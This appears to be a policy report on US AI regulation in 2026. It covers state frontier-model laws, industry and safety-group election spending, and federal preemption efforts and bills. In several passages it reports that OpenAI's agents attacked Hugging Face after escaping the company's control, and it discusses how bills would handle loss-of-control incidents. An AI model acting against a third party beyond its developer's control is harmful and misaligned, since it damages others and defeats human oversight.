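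Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI. The Knight Institute, a centre at Columbia University that defends free expression, filed a brief supporting transparency. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems, and that disclosure lets people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

A victory for California would not settle the same question for the frontier laws. A frontier AI framework contains opinions about which risks are catastrophic and how much testing is enough, whereas the size of a dataset is a fact. A company could argue that the state is forcing it to take a public position on a disputed scientific question. The state has a good reply, because SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework says and mainly requires the company to follow it. The company's argument would be stronger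 against a law that dictated what the framework must conclude.

### Do large firms use regulation to keep out rivals?

Rules with a fixed cost favour large companies. If complying with California's two privacy rules costs a business $39,578 in the first year, that is about 2% of turnover for a software firm with a turnover of $2 million, but a negligible share for a national supermarket chain. Colorado's legislators recognised this when they exempted some small deployers from parts of the 2024 law.

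The frontier laws mostly avoid the problem by setting a $500 million revenue threshold. Developers below it have lighter duties, which cost very little compared with the tens of millions of dollars or more that a frontier developer spends on training.

The lobbying record also makes it less likely that large companies invented these laws to protect themselves. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and a trade group for Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta asked for a veto of SB 315. Anthropic is the main exception, and it too would have to comply with every duty in these laws. OpenAI's later support is easier to explain as self-protection, but by then three large states were going to regulate it whether it agreed or not.

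### The campaign money

The two camps have also fought in elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, the largest on the industry side, started in August 2025. Its main donors are the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates of both parties who want a single, lighter set of national rules.

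The committee announced more money than it had received. By April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). WYSU (2026) reports that the campaign finance group OpenSecrets counted a little over $75 million in donations and $23.5 million in spending in federal filings up to June. The higher figure included promises, and at least one fell through when Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports from the committee's filings that it still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after giving $10 million each to its Democratic and Republican arms.

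Public First, on the other side, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. It had raised $80 million by the summer, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the elections by its own count, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC.

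Meta concentrated on the states. It announced $20 million for a committee in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). It is less clear how much of this Meta spent. The tracker *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026) found $1.6 million of spending in filings up to early March. By May, committees funded by Meta and Google had together spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026).

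These sums are large for a single issue but much smaller than other spending from the technology sector. The crypto industry's super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, as its first major target when he was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent over $8 million against him. Groups that favour AI regulation spent $19 million supporting him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

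Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who received 39% of the vote. The attacks may have hurt Bores, but his supporters had more than twice as much to spend. Lasher was also the favourite from the start and had $10 million in help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He promised to pursue much the same AI policy as Bores, and on election night he told both AI companies that he would not be taking his cues from either of them.

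Leading the Future therefore kept one critic out of Congress but did not gain an ally. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315, thinks such spending is partly meant to signal to other politicians that anyone who pushes for AI rules without the industry's agreement may become the next target. Public First was signaling that it would pay to defend such politicians.

The campaign also caused trouble inside OpenAI. By early June, employees had made 21 donations to Bores, worth $57,500 in total, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. After he lost, many employees protested against their president's role, and Brockman then cancelled the second $25 million.

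### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites an NBC exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In the same poll, 56% called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers.

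Politicians have reason to take this mood seriously, but it is weak evidence of what voters think about frontier laws. The poll covered AI and data centers together, and a voter angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on safety audits. Results also depend on how pollsters ask. Earlier in the year, Blue Rose Research had more than 6,000 people rate 39 issues. AI came 29th, although its importance had risen faster than any other issue's. The Pew Research Center asked more directly about regulation and found that 58% of adults worried the government would not go far enough. That result still doesn't show whether people prefer California's law or Illinois's.

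The committees' success rates are not much better as evidence. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future mostly backed people in safe seats, and several of its riskier choices lost. One was Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, on whom two linked committees spent $4.8 million, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Her defeat was part of a national swing to the Democrats, so AI alone doesn't explain it. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) adds that both networks largely stayed out of the general election after the primaries.

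A few election results will affect policy more directly. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's 2024 law, both won seats in the House. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and Donalds then backed state AI rules that the committee's donors oppose. The industry's spending can still succeed, since blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one. The committee's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

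### How OpenAI and Anthropic came to support SB 315

Anthropic's position changed less. It gave SB 1047 cautious support in 2024 and endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It still preferred a federal law, but wrote that AI progress "won’t wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic (2025)). Its earlier worry that audits would let a state dictate safety methods hardly applied to the Illinois audit, and by June 2026 it was proposing a stricter outside review.

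OpenAI changed its position more abruptly. It opposed SB 1047 and, in early 2025, asked the federal government for relief from state laws. According to Nathan Calvin of Encode, it also worked to weaken both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin over his work on SB 53. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the two laws through the governors' offices. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had such influence.

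In April 2026 OpenAI backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444. It would have shielded frontier developers from civil liability when someone used their models to kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or to cause at least $1 billion in property damage, according to PPC Land (2026). Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported a rival bill, SB 3261, that would have made developers liable for serious harm to children, among other things (Fortune, 2026). Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which includes yearly audits.

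The law OpenAI endorsed was softer than the one it had fought in 2024. SB 315 has no duty of reasonable care and no ban on risky releases, and only the attorney general can enforce its safety duties. The law firm Akerman calls the bill "intentionally modest". The bill neither grants the liability shield that OpenAI wanted in April nor creates new liability for catastrophes.

But softening alone cannot explain the endorsement, because SB 315 is stricter than the California and New York laws. OpenAI could have asked Illinois to copy those laws and leave out the audit, as Calvin had expected. He was pleasantly surprised, and thought the company might have realised that its earlier approach wasn't working.

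Lehane's explanation is mostly strategic. Congress was deadlocked and the large Democratic states were going to regulate anyway, so OpenAI tried to make those states' laws match. He took the idea from data privacy, where technology companies had persuaded many states to pass nearly identical laws that did not let individuals sue. He also hoped that fairly strong safety rules would calm public opposition to AI.

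OpenAI's support also has limits. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) named safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the essential parts of a state law and warned against "policy creep" beyond them. He also wanted states to leave highly technical model reviews to federal experts. OpenAI went somewhat further after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Forkast (2026) reports that it asked California to strengthen SB 53 and, on 9 September, endorsed four more of the state's AI bills, including one on child safety and one on biological threats.

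## Can the federal government override state AI laws?

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a statute, but it has not yet done so. President Trump cannot override them by executive order, so his administration has relied on litigation, a threat to withhold broadband money and pressure on state legislators. No court has yet struck down a state AI law at the administration's request. In Congress, the three main bills on frontier models would now leave stricter state laws in force.

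### What the president can and cannot do

A federal statute can override state law even without an explicit provision to do so, for example if the state rule would defeat the statute's purpose. An executive order has to rest on powers that Congress has granted, and these include no general power to set aside state AI laws. EPIC's Alan Butler wrote in December 2025 that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Butler is an advocate in this dispute, but the law strongly supports his claim.

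The administration can still ask a court to rule that a state law is unconstitutional. It could rely on the commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from the clause that a state may not favour its own businesses over those from elsewhere, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. SB 53 treats developers in Seattle and San Francisco alike, so it does not favour Californians. It affects how out-of-state companies work, but that is rarely enough to invalidate a law. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. A frontier developer would probably have to show that the burden of writing safety plans and reports far outweighs the benefit to the public.

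The federal government can also use grants to influence state laws. Congress may attach conditions to a grant if they are clear, related to its purpose and not coercive. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 the court ruled that Congress could not threaten to withhold all Medicaid money from states that refused to expand the health programme. An agency can add a condition only if Congress has authorised it. When Congress created the main broadband programme in 2021 to connect homes without fast internet, it did not mention AI laws. A state that lost broadband money over a frontier AI law could therefore argue that Congress never authorised the condition and that the condition has little to do with broadband.

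### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but every provision must affect the budget. Senate Republicans therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

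Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn fell apart. But the vote showed that a ban with no federal rules to replace the state ones could not win even a simple majority.

Republican leaders next tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. That failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the AI provisions in the final act deal with how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025.

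### What each part of the order has achieved

The order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. In its best-known case, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's law. Colorado had already been planning to replace the law, and did so before a judge ruled on the department's arguments, so the case set no precedent the department could use against California or New York.

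The funding threat concerns the $42.5 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme. States with "onerous" AI laws were to lose access to "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its networks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue. The funding threat did not deter the states with the strictest plans. After the order, New York completed the RAISE Act, Connecticut passed SB 5 and Illinois passed its audit requirement. The threat may have discouraged bills in other states, but this is hard to measure because legislators seldom explain why they did not introduce a bill.

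The order also involved the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already replaced its law seven weeks earlier. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only sets out how an agency interprets existing law, so even a final version would not bind a court.

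The Commerce Department was also told to list the onerous state laws, and the Federal Communications Commission was told to consider a national disclosure standard for AI. The list cannot void a law, and the commission's power over AI developers is doubtful because its authority covers communications networks.

Finally, Trump asked his advisers to propose a federal law. The White House published a framework for one on 20 March 2026, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Only this part of the order could lead to the kind of preemption Trump wants, and Congress would have to pass the law.

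### The letter against Utah's bill

The White House has also put political pressure on Republican states. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the usual threshold. Its main duties fell on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, who would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days. Developers whose chatbots had a million monthly users and could foreseeably reach minors would also have needed a child protection plan. Whistleblowers could have sued over retaliation.

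A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate, and Fiefia withdrew it.

The letter had no legal force, yet it apparently achieved more than the threats to Democratic states. The White House has much more influence over Republican legislators, who may need its support. Despite the letter, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

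### A trade between federal rules and preemption

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal safety rules in exchange for limits on the states. It would have required frontier-model developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor every six months.

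In return, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" covered everything a developer does before it releases a model. A state could still have made an employer tell applicants about a hiring program, but it could not have passed an AI law requiring the developer to test the underlying model for bias before release. The ban also went beyond laws on catastrophic risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the ban to override AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, and parts of a law on marking AI-generated content.

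The Business Software Alliance and another technology trade group supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, criticised its preemption clause. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that companies would use the clause to challenge a wide range of state laws in court.

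In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought that the draft contained the best federal safety rules yet proposed, but that its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good. This assessment is fair because California's law on training data is unrelated to the federal safety plans that were supposed to replace state rules, so Congress would have removed that protection without a comparable replacement.

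### What the FRONTIER Act requires

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations but has three tiers of developers, with revenue and spending counted over the previous three years:

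| Developer | Additional duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a transparency report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; undergo a yearly audit; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

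Under the spending test, a start-up that has raised and spent billions on a powerful model would need a framework once its revenue over three years passed $50 million. California's SB 53 requires one only when the company's revenue exceeds $500 million in one year.

The incident rules are stricter too. A theft of model weights counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, and so does any loss of control over a model. OpenAI would have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because they had clearly escaped its control.

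A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, something no state frontier law does. The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though lowering it would be more useful as algorithms improve.

The bill would also give the commerce secretary an emergency power that the state laws lack. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Ordinary breaches of the reporting rules would cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce those rules.

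In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the preemption clause and notes that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The July version would have barred states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. It would not have affected general laws, rules for companies that use AI, the protection of minors or states' own purchasing. It was much narrower than the June draft and would probably have left California's law on training data in force. But unlike the June clause, it had no expiry date.

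On 19 November Trahan announced a different approach. In a new summary, she proposes floor preemption, which would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

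### Illinois's audit under both versions

From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Illinois could not have enforced this rule, because outside audits of how a developer manages catastrophic risk were one of the three barred areas. Illinois might have argued that its obligation was not "new", since it enacted the law before Congress acted. That would have been hard to argue, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets.

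Developers would still have faced audits. The federal requirement copies much of Illinois's, including its rules on conflicts of interest and its test of whether a company has "substantially complied" with its own framework. Unlike Illinois's, it would also have a licensed organization judge whether the largest companies' frameworks are adequate.

But some companies would have avoided audits. Suppose a developer has revenue of $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years. Illinois would require an audit, but the federal bill would not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion. Under the July version, nobody could have required one.

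The July version would also have left a gap of up to a year between state and federal rules. Its bar on state laws would have taken effect immediately, but developers would have had a year to publish their first federal framework. If Congress had passed it on 1 March 2027, California would have had to stop enforcing its framework rules that day, although the federal ones might not have applied until March 2028.

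Under floor preemption, Illinois should be able to keep its audit for the $600 million developer, since the federal law would give the public less protection there. The answer is less clear for a company the size of Google. Illinois's audit covers transparency reports and false statements as well as the framework, but the federal assessment would judge whether the precautions are good enough, which is a harder question. A court might find the federal law more protective as a whole, or it might compare the laws duty by duty and keep parts of both. It is unclear from Trahan's summary who would make that comparison, and she had not released the full text as of 29 November.

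A large company might need only one audit even if both laws stayed in force, because Illinois accepts compliance with a federal law whose audits are at least as strict as its own.

Floor preemption gives the industry much less than it wanted. CCIA wants one standard for all 50 states, but a floor overrides only the weaker state laws, which burden companies the least. Keith reports that Butler thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections. If it did, states would have less reason to add their own rules, and companies would have something close to a common standard.

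### Approval, evaluators and liability

Two stricter proposals appeared in the same weeks. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare both with the revised FRONTIER Act:

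| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval before release | No | Yes | No licence, but models must meet government safety standards |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who evaluates models or developers | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Stricter state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

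MONITOR's approval requirement goes further than SB 1047, which would have made developers judge for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release. The lack of agreed tests would matter even more under MONITOR, because officials would have to judge every new frontier model. But requiring approval only before release does little about accidents during development, such as OpenAI's in July.

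Under the SAFE AI draft, evaluators would test a model before the company used it, even internally. They would be well placed to notice a poorly secured test, though the evaluation could still go wrong. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face could have used that federal rule to claim compensation from OpenAI. Hashim and colleagues describe no comparable liability rule in the other two bills.

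The draft would let a federal office limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, given the pace of AI development. State laws would matter most during those 18 months.

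The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act chose not to block state AI laws. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it leaves room for Utah's own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her support is notable after the White House's letter about HB 286, but she was still the draft's only Republican backer in early December.

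### Trump's voluntary accord

Trump has so far preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 he signed an order that asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. When the heads of several leading AI companies urged a slower pace in September, he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

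Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed a one-page accord with six technology companies. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check these controls, hire outside auditors and have their boards review compliance. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing". MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump also called the accord "morally binding", and that Schiff replied that the companies have too much profit at stake to police themselves.

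On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on dates. The companies are to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same January date.

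If the companies keep to this schedule, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires audits. But the accord is no more enforceable than the promises companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, and it cannot displace a state law. If a company publicly claimed to have kept the accord and had not, a state attorney general could sue under consumer protection law, as California has done over OpenAI's statements about its tests.

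### What changes in January

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They can then block any bill that overrides state laws without replacing them with strong federal rules. The prospect of losing control may explain why some Republicans wanted a deal sooner. Obernolte had hoped for a December vote on a package that might include the FRONTIER Act, but as of 4 December Congress had passed none of the three frontier bills.

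But the Democrats cannot enact their own rules alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes, that is 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have.

A compromise is possible because many Republicans want a uniform standard and many Democrats want enforceable safety rules. The June draft offered that trade. But Democrats have less reason to give up state laws now than in June, and each new state law gives them more to lose from preemption. Deadlock would leave regulation to the states, which suits supporters of regulation better than the industry.

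The states are also likely to pass more laws. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, so fewer states are likely to side with the administration in court. The Justice Department can keep challenging state laws until Trump leaves office in January 2029, but it has to persuade a judge each time.
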